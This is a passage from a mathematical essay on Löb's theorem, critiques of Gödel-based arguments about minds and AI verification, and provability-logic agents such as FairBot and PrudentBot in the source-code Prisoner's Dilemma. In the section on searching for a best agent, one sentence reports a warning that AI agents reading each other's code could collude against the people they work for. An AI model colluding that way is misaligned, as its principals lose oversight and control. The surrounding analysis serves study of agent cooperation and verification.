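The theorem is not limited to PA, however. The same textbook applies it to an agent's beliefs. Suppose these beliefs form a decidable set consistent with PA, and let the box mean "PA proves this from my beliefs", where an arithmetical formula describes the set. The three derivability conditions then hold. If the agent believes that 1 + 1 = 3 does not follow from its beliefs, it is committed to "if 1 + 1 = 3 follows from my beliefs, then 1 + 1 = 3". By Löb's theorem, 1 + 1 = 3 then does follow from its beliefs. So if the agent is consistent, it cannot hold that belief about itself. It could still hold it under another description of its beliefs if it did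 not know which formula described them.

### "A mind cannot understand itself"

The philosopher Alexander George (2005) wrote on the website AskPhilosophers that it "follows" from Gödel's result that some basic fact about our minds is beyond our knowledge. He put "follows" in quotation marks and stressed how many assumptions the inference needs. Without those assumptions, the argument fails at the sixth question. PA can describe its own axioms, rules and proofs in full detail, and a quine can print its own code. A consistent PA cannot prove the particular sentence ¬□⊥, but failing to prove that sentence is not the same as failing to understand how one works.

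Gödel gave a more careful version in a 1951 lecture. As Dimen (2025) paraphrases it, if human mathematical reasoning were equivalent to a finite machine, the machine could not fully understand its own operation, in the sense that it could not prove its own consistency. Restricting the claim to proofs of consistency makes it defensible.

### The Lucas–Penrose argument

The philosopher J. R. Lucas argued in 1961 that Gödel's theorem proves minds are not machines, and the mathematician Roger Penrose developed the argument in two books. The argument is strongest when applied to an idealized mind that makes no slips and has no time limit, as in Koellner (2018). Suppose a machine generates exactly the arithmetical sentences that an ideal mathematician can establish. These sentences form a theory F that has listable axioms and contains PA. The ideal mathematician has established everything in F,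 so F is consistent and its Gödel sentence is true, but F does not prove that sentence. The ideal mathematician has therefore established a sentence that the machine does not generate, which contradicts the supposition.

Hilary Putnam gave the standard objection in 1960, and it concerns the fourth question. The mathematician learns from Gödel's proof only that if F is consistent, then G is true, and F proves that too. To conclude that G is true, the mathematician must also know that F is consistent, and there is no general way to see this. Franzén's example, quoted in Rekveld's *more gödel*, is PA with Goldbach's conjecture (every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes) as an extra axiom. This theory is consistent if and only if the conjecture is true, and nobody can see whether it is true by stepping outside the system.

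A defender can answer that mathematicians need to judge only their own methods, not every theory. Penrose argued in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) that mathematicians do not follow obscure rules they could never understand, since they can reduce each step to something obvious. This does not fully answer the objection, because the argument requires the mathematician to know that F is the program that generates all the steps, and that program may be too complicated to understand as a whole even if each step is obvious. Paul Benacerraf concluded in 1967 that a person could be a Turing machine without being able to find out which one.

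Penrose's second argument, in *Shadows of the Mind* (1994), avoids having to identify F. Chalmers (1995), in *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics*, considered it much more interesting and novel than the first. It runs as follows:

1. Suppose, for the sake of argument, that I am F: my methods establish exactly what F proves.
2. I know that my methods are sound. So, on this supposition, F is sound.
3. Let F′ be F with "I am F" as an extra axiom. On the supposition, F′ is sound too, and so its Gödel sentence is true.
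4. I have just derived that sentence from "I am F". If F captures my methods, F′ should therefore prove it.
5. F′ does not prove its own Gödel sentence. So I am not F, whatever F is.

The weak point is the second step. A version of the Knower paradox derives a contradiction from unrestricted knowledge of one's own reliability, without assuming anything about machines. Let K(x) mean "I know x", and let D be a sentence equivalent to ¬K(D). Whatever I know is true, so K(D) → D. Then K(D) implies ¬K(D), so ¬K(D) holds, and therefore D does too. I have now proved D from principles I supposedly know, so I should know D, but I have also proved that I don't. Since such knowledge leads to a contradiction by itself, a contradiction that depends on it is poor evidence against mechanism.

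The Stanford Encyclopedia reports a wide consensus that arguments of this type fail. They still have supporters, and Mind Matters (2025) restates the simpler version with approval. Gödel himself concluded that either the human mind infinitely surpasses every finite machine, or there are equations in integers whose solvability humans could never settle. He believed the first on philosophical grounds, and accepted that the theorems are compatible with the second.

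### "No AI can be verified"

This claim usually relies on Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953. By this theorem, if some programs compute functions with a given property and others don't, no algorithm can decide for every program whether the function it computes has that property.

The proof turns a decider for the property into a decider for halting. Suppose the function that is undefined on every input lacks the property (if it has the property, use the opposite property instead), and let F be some program with the property. Given a program p and an input x, we can write a new program that first runs p on x, ignores the result, and then runs F on its own input. If p halts on x, the new program computes the same function as F, so it has the property. If p doesn't halt on x, the new program never returns anything, so it lacks the property. Deciding whether the new program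 has the property would therefore decide whether p halts on x.

The most important words in Rice's theorem are "for every program". Some individual programs are easy to verify. For example, a program that returns its input plus 1 halts on every input, and the proof takes one line. A question about one fixed program can't be undecidable in Rice's sense, because either the algorithm that always prints "yes" or the one that always prints "no" is correct. The theorem also doesn't rule out a verifier that sometimes gives no answer, or prevent developers from writing a program together with a proof that it is correct. It does not cover properties of the code itself, such as its length.

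*What AI Cannot Solve* (2026) correctly says that the limit applies to guarantees across all inputs or within one proof system, and does not make every instance unsolvable. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) cites undecidability under the heading "Alignment is not solvable", but accepts that narrow problems may be solvable and denies only that solving them would give general guarantees. It also reports a result that verifying alignment properties of feed-forward neural networks is NP-hard. This is a different obstacle because it concerns the amount of computation required, and it may matter more in practice.

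### Two recent arguments about AI

Gumbau Mezquita (2026) argues in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* that no algorithm can certify the safety of a highly expressive AGI infallibly, completely and tractably. Rice's theorem rules out a universal verifier over unlimited inputs. For finite hardware, the paper uses Boris Trakhtenbrot's 1950 theorem that no machine can list the first-order sentences true in every finite structure. Gödel's theorem is supposed to rule out the remaining option of fixing a theory F in advance and proving safety in it.

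The Gödel argument does fairly well on the first four questions. In it, F is any consistent theory with listable axioms that contains PA. The claim that first-order logic is too weak to contain PA is a minor error, since PA is a first-order theory. PA has unintended structures, but it can still prove facts about programs.

The argument is incomplete on the fifth question. Gumbau Mezquita asserts that some systems are safe although F cannot prove it, but gives no example. One example is a program that searches for a contradiction in F and does harm only if it finds one. If F is consistent, this program is safe, but F cannot prove that without proving its own consistency. So the assertion is true. But a developer could delete the search and have a provably safe program that does the same things. Neither the argument nor this example shows that F would be unable to prove the safety of a system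 anyone would want to build.

The conclusion that verifiably safe AGI is structurally impossible therefore goes too far. The paper concedes that one can verify a fixed system at a given moment. It bases the stronger claim on self-modification, because no algorithm can predict in every case whether the system will stay safe after its next change. This is Rice's theorem again, and it rules out only an algorithm that works in every case. A designer could still restrict the system to changes that come with a proof of safety.

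Panigrahy and Sharan (2025) name their sentence in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning*. They call an AI system accurate if it never gives a wrong answer, though it may abstain, and trusted if some people assume it is accurate. It reasons at human level if it has some chance of solving every problem for which a human has a provably correct solution. They prove that no system can meet all three definitions.

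In the simplest case, the system A always halts and gives the same answer each time. The program from the halting problem proof runs A on its own code to check whether it halts, then loops forever if A outputs yes and stops otherwise. If A is accurate, it cannot output yes, because the program would then loop. So the program halts, and people who trust A can prove this, but A cannot output the correct answer. Panigrahy and Sharan extend the result to randomized systems, to planning and to other properties of programs, including whether a program enters a harmful state.

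This argument passes the procedure's checks. A's answers are listable, the ability to run programs takes the place of arithmetic, accuracy is an explicit assumption, and the undecided sentence, "this program halts", is the one the conclusion needs. Panigrahy and Sharan acknowledge that A might still solve a vast number of interesting problems.

I would not conclude from it that people reason better than machines, however, and they do not claim this.

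People prove only that if A is accurate, the program halts, and a machine can prove that too. To conclude that the program halts, they must also trust that A is accurate, and that trust may rest only on a good track record. The construction also works against a person. If the program consults Anna instead of A, and she never gives a wrong answer, the program halts. Everyone who trusts her, except Anna herself, can correctly say that it halts.

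## Working out what agents that act on proofs will do

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets 2 points, and if both defect, each gets 0. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other loses 1. Defecting earns a player one point more whatever the other player does, so two players who choose independently in a single round both defect, although each would get more if both cooperated.

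The problem changes if the players are programs that read each other's source code before choosing. CliqueBot reconstructs its own source code, as a quine does, then cooperates if the opponent's code is identical and defects otherwise. Two CliqueBots cooperate, and neither player can gain by submitting a different program, because the other player's CliqueBot would then defect. But adding a blank line to one copy makes both defect.

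### FairBot and PrudentBot

Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, studied programs that respond to what the opponent does instead of how its programmer wrote it. Let X(Y) be the arithmetical sentence "X cooperates with Y". FairBot (FB) cooperates with X exactly when PA proves that X cooperates with FairBot:

FB(X) ↔ □X(FB)

FairBot is unexploitable, meaning that it never cooperates with a program that defects against it. If FairBot cooperates with X, then PA proves X(FB), the statement that X cooperates with FairBot. Assuming PA is sound, that statement is true.

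When FairBot plays itself, mutual cooperation and mutual defection both look self-consistent. Vladimir Slepnev was the first to show, using Löb's theorem, which one occurs. For two FairBots with different source code, let A be the sentence "the first FairBot cooperates" and B the sentence "the second FairBot cooperates".

1. PA proves □B → A and □A → B, by the definition of FairBot.
2. PA proves □(A ∧ B) → (□A ∧ □B), because a proof of both sentences yields a proof of each.
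3. PA therefore proves □(A ∧ B) → (A ∧ B).
4. By Löb's theorem, PA proves A ∧ B, so both FairBots find the proofs they need and cooperate.

Two FairBots cooperate because each needs a proof in order to cooperate and defects by default. If two programs instead cooperate by default and defect exactly when PA proves that the opponent defects, they both defect, even though this rule sounds more generous than FairBot's. The argument is the same, with "defects" in place of "cooperates".

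The two FairBots can cooperate even if they search for proofs in different theories. Barasz and colleagues point out that a FairBot using PA plus □⊥ (the false axiom that PA is inconsistent) cooperates with one using PA plus ¬□⊥. However, the first FairBot can be exploited, because it would also cooperate with a program that cooperates if PA is inconsistent and defects otherwise. Since PA is consistent, that program defects.

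FairBot also cooperates with CooperateBot (CB), which cooperates with everyone, so FairBot gets 2 points when it could have had 3 by defecting. Barasz and colleagues regard this as a real defect. They compare CooperateBot to a cold virus, which could mutate to make its host sicker but almost certainly won't, yet nobody feels obliged to infect their friends in return.

PrudentBot (PB) avoids this by also checking how the opponent treats DefectBot (DB), which always defects. It cooperates with X if PA proves that X cooperates with PrudentBot, and PA+1 proves that X defects against DefectBot. PA+1 is PA with its own consistency, ¬□⊥, as an extra axiom. Since PA+1 proves a sentence exactly when PA proves that ¬□⊥ implies it, the definition is

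PB(X) ↔ □X(PB) ∧ □(¬□⊥ → ¬X(DB))

PrudentBot is unexploitable for the same reason as FairBot. With provability logic, one can work out what it does in each match by a routine calculation instead of looking for a new Löbian argument every time.

### Provability logic

The formulas of provability logic, or GL, contain variables, the usual logical connectives, ⊥ and □. Its axioms are

- every propositional tautology,
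- □(A → B) → (□A → □B),
- □(□A → A) → □A.

The two rules are modus ponens and inferring □A from a theorem A. The last axiom is the version of Löb's theorem that PA proves about itself. D3, □A → □□A, does not need to be an axiom, because one can derive it by substituting A ∧ □A for A in the last axiom.

If GL proves a formula, PA proves every sentence that results from replacing its variables with arithmetical sentences. In 1976 Robert Solovay proved the converse, that GL proves the formula if PA proves all of those sentences. GL therefore captures everything PA can prove in general about its own provability in this language. It does not prove the reflection principle □p → p. *A primer on provability logic* concludes that nobody has to memorize the axioms, because one can show that GL proves a formula by arguing that PA proves the corresponding sentences.

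Two programs that react to each other give a pair of equations, and such equations can misbehave. If each program simply did whatever the other does, mutual cooperation and mutual defection would both be solutions. If one copied the other while the other did the opposite, there would be no solution. The modal fixed-point theorem, which Dick de Jongh and Giovanni Sambin proved independently in 1975, excludes both cases when every reference to the unknown is inside a box. Suppose p occurs in A(p) only inside boxes. Then there is a formula B without p, and with no new variables, such that

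GL ⊢ B ↔ A(B),

and any two such formulas are provably equivalent.

For example, the equation p ↔ □p, which Henkin's sentence satisfies, has the solution ⊤, a fixed true sentence. The equation p ↔ ¬□p has the solution ¬□⊥, so Gödel's sentence is provably equivalent to the consistency of PA. The theorem extends to several equations at once. Uniqueness also extends to arithmetical sentences, so if two of them satisfy the same equation in PA, PA proves them equivalent.

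Barasz and colleagues use this to define a class of programs with predictable matches. A program X is a modal agent of rank k if there are modal agents Y₁, …, Yₙ of lower rank and a modal formula φ, with all its variables inside boxes, such that for every program Z,

PA ⊢ X(Z) ↔ φ(Z(X), Z(Y₁), …, Z(Yₙ)).

X's action depends only on what PA can prove about how Z acts against X and against some simpler agents. FairBot has rank 0, and PrudentBot has rank 1 because it refers to DefectBot. CliqueBot is not a modal agent because it distinguishes between programs that provably behave alike.

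### Evaluating a match on a chain of worlds

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a way to evaluate GL's formulas using "possible worlds", some of which are accessible from others. A match between modal agents needs only a chain of worlds numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on. Connectives such as ∧ and → follow their ordinary truth tables within each world, and □φ is true at a world if φ is true at all lower-numbered worlds.

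No world is lower than world 0, so every boxed formula is true at world 0, including □⊥. □⊥ is false at every higher world, because ⊥ is false at world 0. The calculation then has four steps.

1. Write each program's action as a formula, and do the same for any simpler match it refers to.
2. Evaluate the formulas at world 0, then at world 1, and so on. The value of a boxed formula depends only on worlds that are already done, so there is no circularity.
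3. Stop when every boxed formula has the same value at two neighboring worlds.
4. Read off the action. If its formula has settled on true, the program cooperates, and otherwise it defects.

The stopping rule works because a boxed formula can only change from true to false. Its value at the next world depends only on the values of the boxed formulas at the current one, so if none of them changes from one world to the next, none will change after that.

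If PA is sound, the settled value gives the actual outcome. By the fixed-point theorem, each action is equivalent to a formula without variables, and every such formula is equivalent to a combination of ⊥, □⊥, □□⊥ and so on. These are all false if PA is sound, and the ones in the formula are also false at a high enough world, so the formula has the same value there as in reality. The lower worlds show what can be proved. PA proves the sentence if it is true at every world, and PA+1 proves it if it is true at every world from 1 up.

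| Action | Formula | World 0 | World 1 | World 2 | World 3 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FB(CB) | □⊤ | true | true | true | true | cooperates |
| FB(DB) | □⊥ | true | false | false | false | defects |
| FB(FB) | □FB(FB) | true | true | true | true | cooperates |
| FB(PB) | □PB(FB) | true | true | true | true | cooperates |
| PB(CB) | □⊤ ∧ □(¬□⊥ → ¬⊤) | true | true | false | false | defects |
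| PB(DB) | □⊥ ∧ □(¬□⊥ → ¬⊥) | true | false | false | false | defects |
| PB(FB) | □FB(PB) ∧ □(¬□⊥ → ¬FB(DB)) | true | true | true | true | cooperates |
| PB(PB) | □PB(PB) ∧ □(¬□⊥ → ¬PB(DB)) | true | true | true | true | cooperates |

When PrudentBot plays CooperateBot, the first part of PrudentBot's formula, □⊤, is always true. The second part is □(¬□⊥ → ¬⊤). The implication inside the box is true at world 0, where ¬□⊥ is false, and false from world 1 on, so the second part is true at worlds 0 and 1 and false from world 2 on. PrudentBot therefore defects and gets 3 points.

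Against FairBot, the second part holds if FairBot defects against DefectBot at every lower world except 0. The second row shows that it does, so this part is always true. That leaves PB(FB) ↔ □FB(PB) and FB(PB) ↔ □PB(FB), which have the same circular form as the formulas for two FairBots.

A common mistake is to judge a formula by its first few values. Arbital's *Modal combat*, a page on a website of mathematical explanations, pits FairBot against a contrary program that cooperates unless PA proves that FairBot cooperates with it. The contrary program's action is ¬□FB(contrary), and FairBot's is □contrary(FB). Here are the values, world by world:

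| Program | World 0 | World 1 | World 2 | World 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contrary program | false | false | true | true |
| FairBot | true | false | false | false |

The contrary program cooperates while FairBot defects, so FairBot exploits it. Arbital gives a correct formula for the contrary program's action, equivalent to ¬□□⊥, but calls the formula arithmetically false. It is true, because it holds at every world except 0 and 1. The page is still right that FairBot defects.

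### Why PrudentBot needs PA+1

Suppose PrudentBot made both checks in PA, so that the second part of its formula was □¬X(DB). To cooperate with FairBot, it would need a PA proof that FairBot defects against DefectBot. FairBot does defect, but only because PA has no proof that DefectBot cooperates. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) explains that PA cannot prove that such a search fails without proving its own consistency.

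On the chain, ¬FB(DB) is false at world 0, so □¬FB(DB) is false from world 1 on, and the altered PrudentBot defects against FairBot. It also defects against a copy of itself, for the same reason. PA+1 excludes world 0, so the check succeeds there. A still stronger theory, which adds the consistency of PA+1 and so on, would let PrudentBot cooperate with more programs without becoming exploitable.

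The need for a consistency assumption is easy to miss. In the comments on *Payorian cooperation is easy with Kripke frames*, a tutorial on possible-worlds calculations, its author recalls not seeing why anyone needed one until working out FairBot's match against DefectBot.

PrudentBot cooperates with FairBot and defects against CooperateBot. Barasz and colleagues show that no agent of rank 0, which would be simpler because it never checks the opponent's action towards DefectBot, can do both. Suppose such an agent X provably cooperates with FairBot. Then FairBot provably cooperates with X, as CooperateBot does. X's formula depends only on what PA proves about the opponent's action towards X, so it gives the same result in both matches, and X cooperates with CooperateBot too.

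### Software for modal agents

Mihaly Barasz and Marcello Herreshoff, who co-authored the 2014 paper, wrote a program that computes what two modal agents do, and used it to check the paper's examples. Deciding whether GL proves a formula is PSPACE-complete, which means it is as hard as any problem solvable with a polynomial amount of memory, but the program was fast enough for agents as simple as these.

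ModalAgents, a 2026 library by Berns, formalizes the modal agents of the 2014 paper in the proof assistant Lean. Lean checks each step of a proof, so users do not have to trust that someone programmed the calculation correctly. According to Duclaux and colleagues, ModalAgents puts no limit on the length of proofs and has no evaluator for running programs. Duclaux and colleagues built their own Lean library for programs with limited proof search. Another Lean library, FormalizedFormalLogic's *ProvabilityLogic*, covers provability logics themselves.

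### Cooperation without Löb's theorem

Andrew Critch, who had asked for a more intuitive proof of Löb's theorem, later publicized a lemma by James Payor that can take its place here. Payor's lemma states that if ⊢ □(□x → x) → x, then ⊢ x. The proof is short:

| Line | Sentence | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | x → (□x → x) | tautology |
| 2 | □x → □(□x → x) | D1 and D2 on line 1 |
| 3 | □(□x → x) → x | the assumption |
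| 4 | □x → x | lines 2 and 3 |
| 5 | □(□x → x) | D1 on line 4 |
| 6 | x | lines 3 and 5 |

The proof uses neither D3 nor the diagonal lemma, and it contains no self-referential sentence like ψ in the proof of Löb's theorem. But Payor's lemma assumes more than Löb's theorem does. The proof derives line 4 from the lemma's assumption, and line 4 is all that Löb's theorem needs.

*Payor's Lemma in Natural Language* (Critch, 2023) interprets x as "everyone in the group cooperates" and □x → x as "the group is trustworthy", meaning that the group cooperates if its cooperation is verifiable. The lemma's assumption is then that the group cooperates if it is verifiably trustworthy.

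To apply this to three agents, *Modal Fixpoint Cooperation without Löb's Theorem* lets each use its own theory extending PA. Let A, B and C say that the respective agents cooperate, let E be A ∧ B ∧ C, and let ■φ mean that all three theories prove φ. Each agent cooperates if its own theory proves ■E → E. If all three theories prove this, all three agents cooperate, so

⊢ ■(■E → E) → E.

D1 and D2 hold for ■ because they hold for each theory separately. Payor's lemma with ■ as the box then gives ⊢ E, so everyone provably cooperates. Critch counts about 6 lines of logic, compared with about 18 for an argument that first proves Löb's theorem.

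One reader worried that the agents would also cooperate for a bad reason. If a theory proved that there was no proof of E, then "if E is provable, E is true" would hold trivially. But no consistent theory of this kind can prove that a sentence has no proof, which was the third exercise on Löb's theorem. The worry is still reasonable, because → does not express causal dependence between its two sides. This also causes the five-and-ten problem for agents that reason about their own actions.

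For two players, the corresponding rule is A ↔ □(□A → B), which means that an agent cooperates exactly when PA proves that the opponent cooperates if there is a proof that the agent does. This is equivalent to FairBot's rule, A ↔ □B.

- Suppose □B. Then □(□A → B), because B implies □A → B. So A holds.
- Suppose A. Then □(□A → B), and D3 puts another box in front. Since □(□A → B) is provably equivalent to A, this gives □A, and D3 gives □□A. With □(□A → B), D2 then yields □B.

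Payor's lemma therefore explains more simply why FairBots cooperate, but it doesn't provide a new kind of two-player agent. It is attractive mainly because it might still work where D3 fails or takes a lot of resources to use. *Self-Referential Probabilistic Logic Admits the Payor's Lemma* proposes a probabilistic version, although its author later called the post's framing "somewhat confused".

*Is there only one FairBot?* asks whether every unexploitable agent of rank 0 that cooperates with itself has a formula equivalent to FairBot's. A FairBot that searches for proofs in PA+1 is a counterexample. It is unexploitable if PA is sound, and it still cooperates with itself by Löb's theorem. But it cooperates with a program that cooperates exactly when PA is consistent, whereas the original FairBot defects against that program.

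### The search for a best agent

PrudentBot does better than FairBot against CooperateBot and equally well in the other matches tabulated above. Arbital states that PrudentBot dominates FairBot, which is wrong if "dominates" means doing at least as well against every modal agent. One counterexample is an agent that cooperates with X exactly when PA proves that X cooperates with CooperateBot. It cooperates with FairBot, which cooperates in return and gets 2 points, but it defects against PrudentBot, which gets 0.

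Barasz and colleagues show that this problem is general. If two modal agents act differently against some modal agent, there is a modal agent that cooperates with the first and defects against the second. Their example is TrollBot, which cooperates with X exactly when PA proves that X cooperates with DefectBot. TrollBot defects against itself, because its action there is given by □□⊥, which is false. To get TrollBot's cooperation, an agent must lose a point to DefectBot.

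A natural response is to disregard opponents designed to punish good play. Barasz and colleagues think that nobody should expect to meet a naturally occurring TrollBot, and that PrudentBot may be good enough against the agents one would meet. They did not find a precise version of this idea, and they describe two further obstacles.

JustBot cooperates with X exactly when PA proves that X cooperates with FairBot. It acts just like FairBot against every modal agent. But a program that cooperates only with FairBot's exact source code can exploit JustBot, so testing an agent only against modal agents is not enough to tell whether it is safe.

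The second is a family of agents called WaitFairBot. For a given number K, WaitFairBot's formula is false at worlds 0 to K whatever the opponent does, just as DefectBot's is, so PA cannot prove that WaitFairBot cooperates. If K is large enough, a modal agent that defects against DefectBot has settled on defecting by world K, so it defects against WaitFairBot there too. WaitFairBot cooperates only if its opponent cooperates at world K and at every later world already evaluated, so the two never reach mutual cooperation. CooperateBot does reach mutual cooperation with WaitFairBot, because it cooperates without needing a proof.

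How well the approach works also depends on the game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, FairBot and PrudentBot form a strong Nash equilibrium, so no player or group can gain by switching programs. But *Modal Combat for games other than the prisoner's dilemma* reports that modal agents have no equilibrium in matching pennies, where one player wins if the two choices match and the other wins if they differ. Players normally handle that game by randomizing, which modal agents cannot do.

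Even in the Prisoner's Dilemma, the results do not show that intelligent agents will cooperate. Barasz and colleagues say "no, not yet" to that conclusion, because their setting assumes a perfectly reliable exchange of source code and possibly intractable computations. Some researchers prefer programs that simulate their opponents and need no logic of this kind. Cooperation between programs is also not always desirable. Levine warns that AI agents able to read each other's code could collude against the people they work for.

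The most pessimistic judgement on the search for a best agent is in an unsigned, undated comment below Arbital's page. The comment mentions logical inductors, so it must date from 2016 or later. The commenter thinks the evidence is against "any deeply useful form of optimality" for modal agents, and now regards the framework as a way to study a few basic concepts in decision theory, not as an essential part of MIRI's research. This is an opinion, not an impossibility theorem, but the obstacles of 2014 support it. By the time of the comment, the commenter had moved most of their decision theory work to logical inductors, which they found less restrictive than provability logic.

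## Accounting for proof length when the search is limited

FairBot defects when PA has no proof that its opponent cooperates. A program that searched for such a proof without a limit would never defect against DefectBot, because it would search forever. To make the program stop, Critch (2016) defines FairBotₖ, which searches only proofs of at most k symbols. It cooperates if one of them proves that its opponent cooperates, and defects otherwise.

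The arithmetical sentence □ₖφ expresses that φ has a proof of at most k symbols, and ⊢ₖ φ is the same claim made from outside the theory. This limit still allows an enormous search. With an alphabet of 20 symbols, there are 20^k strings of k symbols, so researchers work out what proof-searching programs do by mathematical argument instead of running them.

### Three statements about a failed search

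Duclaux and colleagues warn against confusing these:

- ⊬ₖ φ: there is no proof of φ with at most k symbols.
- ⊢ₖ ¬φ: there is a proof of φ's negation with at most k symbols.
- ⊢ ¬□ₖφ: the theory proves, at whatever length, that φ has no proof of at most k symbols.

Suppose PA's shortest proof of φ has 1,000 symbols and the budget is 100. Then the first statement is correct. If PA is sound, φ is true, so the second is false. The third is correct because there are finitely many strings of at most 100 symbols, and a proof in PA can show, case by case, that none of them is a proof of φ. That case-by-case proof may be far longer than 100 symbols.

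A consistent PA never proves that a sentence has no proof of any length. But when a search with a limited budget finds no proof, PA can always prove that the search fails, and the length of that proof is what matters.

### Stronger theories can have much shorter proofs

In 1936, Gödel announced a theorem about proof length, measured in lines. A version also holds for length measured in symbols. Let PA+1 be PA with its own consistency as an extra axiom. If PA is consistent, then for any computable function f, however fast it grows, there are a theorem of PA and a number n such that the theorem has a PA+1 proof of n symbols but no PA proof of f(n) or fewer symbols.

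Andrzej Ehrenfeucht and Jan Mycielski published a short proof of this kind of result in 1971. Let Con be ¬□⊥, the extra axiom of PA+1, and let χ be any sentence.

1. PA+1 proves Con ∨ χ in a couple of steps, because Con is an axiom. The length n of this proof is easy to calculate from χ.
2. PA proves Con ∨ χ exactly when PA plus □⊥ proves χ.
3. Suppose that whenever PA proves Con ∨ χ, it does so within f(n) symbols. We could then decide whether PA plus □⊥ proves χ, by checking every string of up to f(n) symbols.
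4. No algorithm can decide this for every χ, because PA plus □⊥ is consistent and contains Q. If a program could, the diagonal lemma would give a sentence D equivalent to "the program answers no when asked about D". The theory can verify whatever the program answers, so it would prove D after a "no" and refute D after a "yes". Either the program is wrong or the theory is inconsistent.

The sentences this argument produces are artificial. A more natural example is Con(n), the sentence "PA has no proof of a contradiction with at most n symbols". PA+1 proves Con(n) by applying its extra axiom to the number n, which takes about log₂ n binary digits to write. For n = 2^1000, that is about 1,000 digits, which appear a few times in a proof that is otherwise the same for every n.

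Without that axiom, PA needs at least n^ε symbols to prove Con(n), for some fixed ε > 0, as Harvey Friedman showed in unpublished work in 1979 and Pavel Pudlák showed in 1986. If ε were 1/20, the PA proof for n = 2^1000 would have at least 2^50 symbols, or about a million billion.

The bound comes from a version of Gödel's second theorem that tracks proof length. Let G be a sentence that PA proves equivalent to ¬□ₙG. If PA proved G within n symbols, it could also verify that proof and so prove □ₙG, which contradicts G. Suppose the whole contradiction takes n^d symbols, where d depends on how many symbols PA needs to verify a proof. Then PA has a short proof that Con(n^d) implies G, so any proof of Con(n^d) gives a slightly longer proof of G. Since G has no proof of n or fewer symbols, any PA proof of Con(n^d) needs about n symbols or more.

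Pudlák also found an upper bound polynomial in n. A proof that checks every string would be much longer. The shorter proof uses the fact that a proof of n symbols contains only formulas of limited complexity. PA cannot define truth for all arithmetical sentences, but it can define truth for sentences up to a given complexity and then show that short proofs have only true conclusions.

### Löb's theorem with a budget

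Critch proved a version of Löb's theorem for limited searches. In the form that Duclaux and colleagues use, it concerns a formula φ[k] about a number k. Suppose the theory proves, for all k above some k₁ at once, that

□ₖφ[k] → φ[k].

Then there is a threshold k₂ such that ⊢ₖ φ[k] for every k above k₂.

The proof assumes that the theory can express every computable function, write the number k in about log k symbols, and use abbreviations for long formulas. It also assumes that if a sentence has a proof of ℓ symbols, the theory can prove that fact with a proof whose length is at most a constant times ℓ.

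The argument follows the earlier proof of Löb's theorem, with a second, much smaller budget m. We can take m to be (log k)², rounded up.

1. The diagonal lemma gives a formula ψ[k] that is provably equivalent to □ₘψ[k] → φ[k].
2. Reasoning in the theory, suppose □ₘψ[k]. As before, we turn the proof of ψ[k] into a proof of φ[k] by unpacking ψ[k] and adding a check of the original proof. The cost depends on m and log k, so for large k the result fits within k symbols. This gives □ₖφ[k].
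3. By the assumption, φ[k] follows. The theory has now proved □ₘψ[k] → φ[k], and therefore ψ[k], for all large k at once.
4. That is a single proof of fixed length. Applying it to a particular k adds only a multiple of log k symbols, so for large k there is a proof of ψ[k] with at most m symbols.
5. The theory can check this proof, which gives □ₘψ[k] and then φ[k]. The total is still far below k symbols.

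The compact notation for numbers is essential. If the theory wrote k as k strokes, the fourth step would already use more than m symbols.

Let φ[k] be the statement "FairBotₖ cooperates with FairBotₖ". If φ[k] has a proof of at most k symbols, FairBotₖ finds one and cooperates, and the theory can prove this for all k at once. So for every k above some threshold, such a proof exists, and both copies find it and cooperate. If k is too small for such a proof, both defect.

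Critch contrasts this with earlier results by Moshe Tennenholtz (2004) and Lance Fortnow (2009), which, like CliqueBot, relied on testing whether two programs are equal.

### What needed repair

Critch's theorem appeared in the *Journal of Symbolic Logic* in 2019. In July 2026, Levine asked the AI model GPT-5.6 Sol to audit a collection of open problems, and the model found a gap in the published proof and proposed a repair. Critch corrected the theorem's hypothesis on July 28.

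Levine now mentions the "internal domination" that the theorem requires, but does not describe the gap. The term probably refers to a more general version of the theorem, in which the budget is some function f(k) instead of k. The second step above uses the fact that the budget eventually exceeds what checking proofs requires. Since that step takes place inside the theory, the theory must be able to prove this fact; its truth alone is not enough.

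An example shows what could go wrong. Let f(k) be 0 if k codes a proof of a contradiction in PA, and k otherwise. If PA is consistent, f(k) always equals k, but PA cannot prove that. Let φ[k] be "k does not code a proof of a contradiction in PA". PA can prove, for all k at once, that if φ[k] has a proof of at most f(k) symbols, then φ[k] holds:

- If k does not code a contradiction, φ[k] is true.
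- If k does code one, f(k) is 0, and no proof has 0 symbols.

If the theorem applied here, its argument would let PA prove φ[k] for all large k at once. PA could then check the remaining numbers one by one and so prove its own consistency. The theorem therefore needs the stronger hypothesis. The FairBots meet it because their budget is k, and PA can prove that k outgrows any fixed power of log k.

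### A machine-checked version

Critch worked with a general proof system, assuming only that it was efficient. Duclaux and colleagues (November 2026) use a specific one, S, which is PA with two extra constants, for "cooperate" and "defect", and an axiom that one is 0 and the other is 1, without specifying which. The length of a proof is the number of symbols in it, counting a formula again each time it recurs.

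The bounded Löb argument relies on a proof that S can check its own proofs with at most polynomial overhead, of degree 16, rather than assuming that the overhead is linear. This bound is sufficient because the argument checks only proofs whose length is a power of log k. Raising that length to the 16th power still gives a power of log k, which is below k when k is large enough.

The development takes about 159,000 lines in the proof assistant Lean. About 96,000 of them establish how much proof length self-checking requires, the counterpart of the step in Löb's theorem that textbooks tend to skip. AI agents built on Anthropic's Claude models wrote most of the code in about two months, while the human researchers designed the definitions and statements. Lean checks every proof, so a reader needs to trust only the ten basic definitions and the underlying logic library. An earlier version, *Proving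 Your Way to Cooperation* (2026), covered nine programs, and its automated pipeline re-proved 40 of the 45 results about their matches.

The new library covers twelve programs. They form 78 pairings, counting each program against itself, and Duclaux and colleagues determine the outcome of 69.

One of these outcomes settles a question that Critch and two co-authors left open in 2022 about FairBotₖ and its mirror image, CupodBot. They call FairBotₖ DupocBot, for "defect unless proof of cooperation". CupodBot, for "cooperate unless proof of defection", cooperates unless it finds a proof of at most k symbols that its opponent defects.

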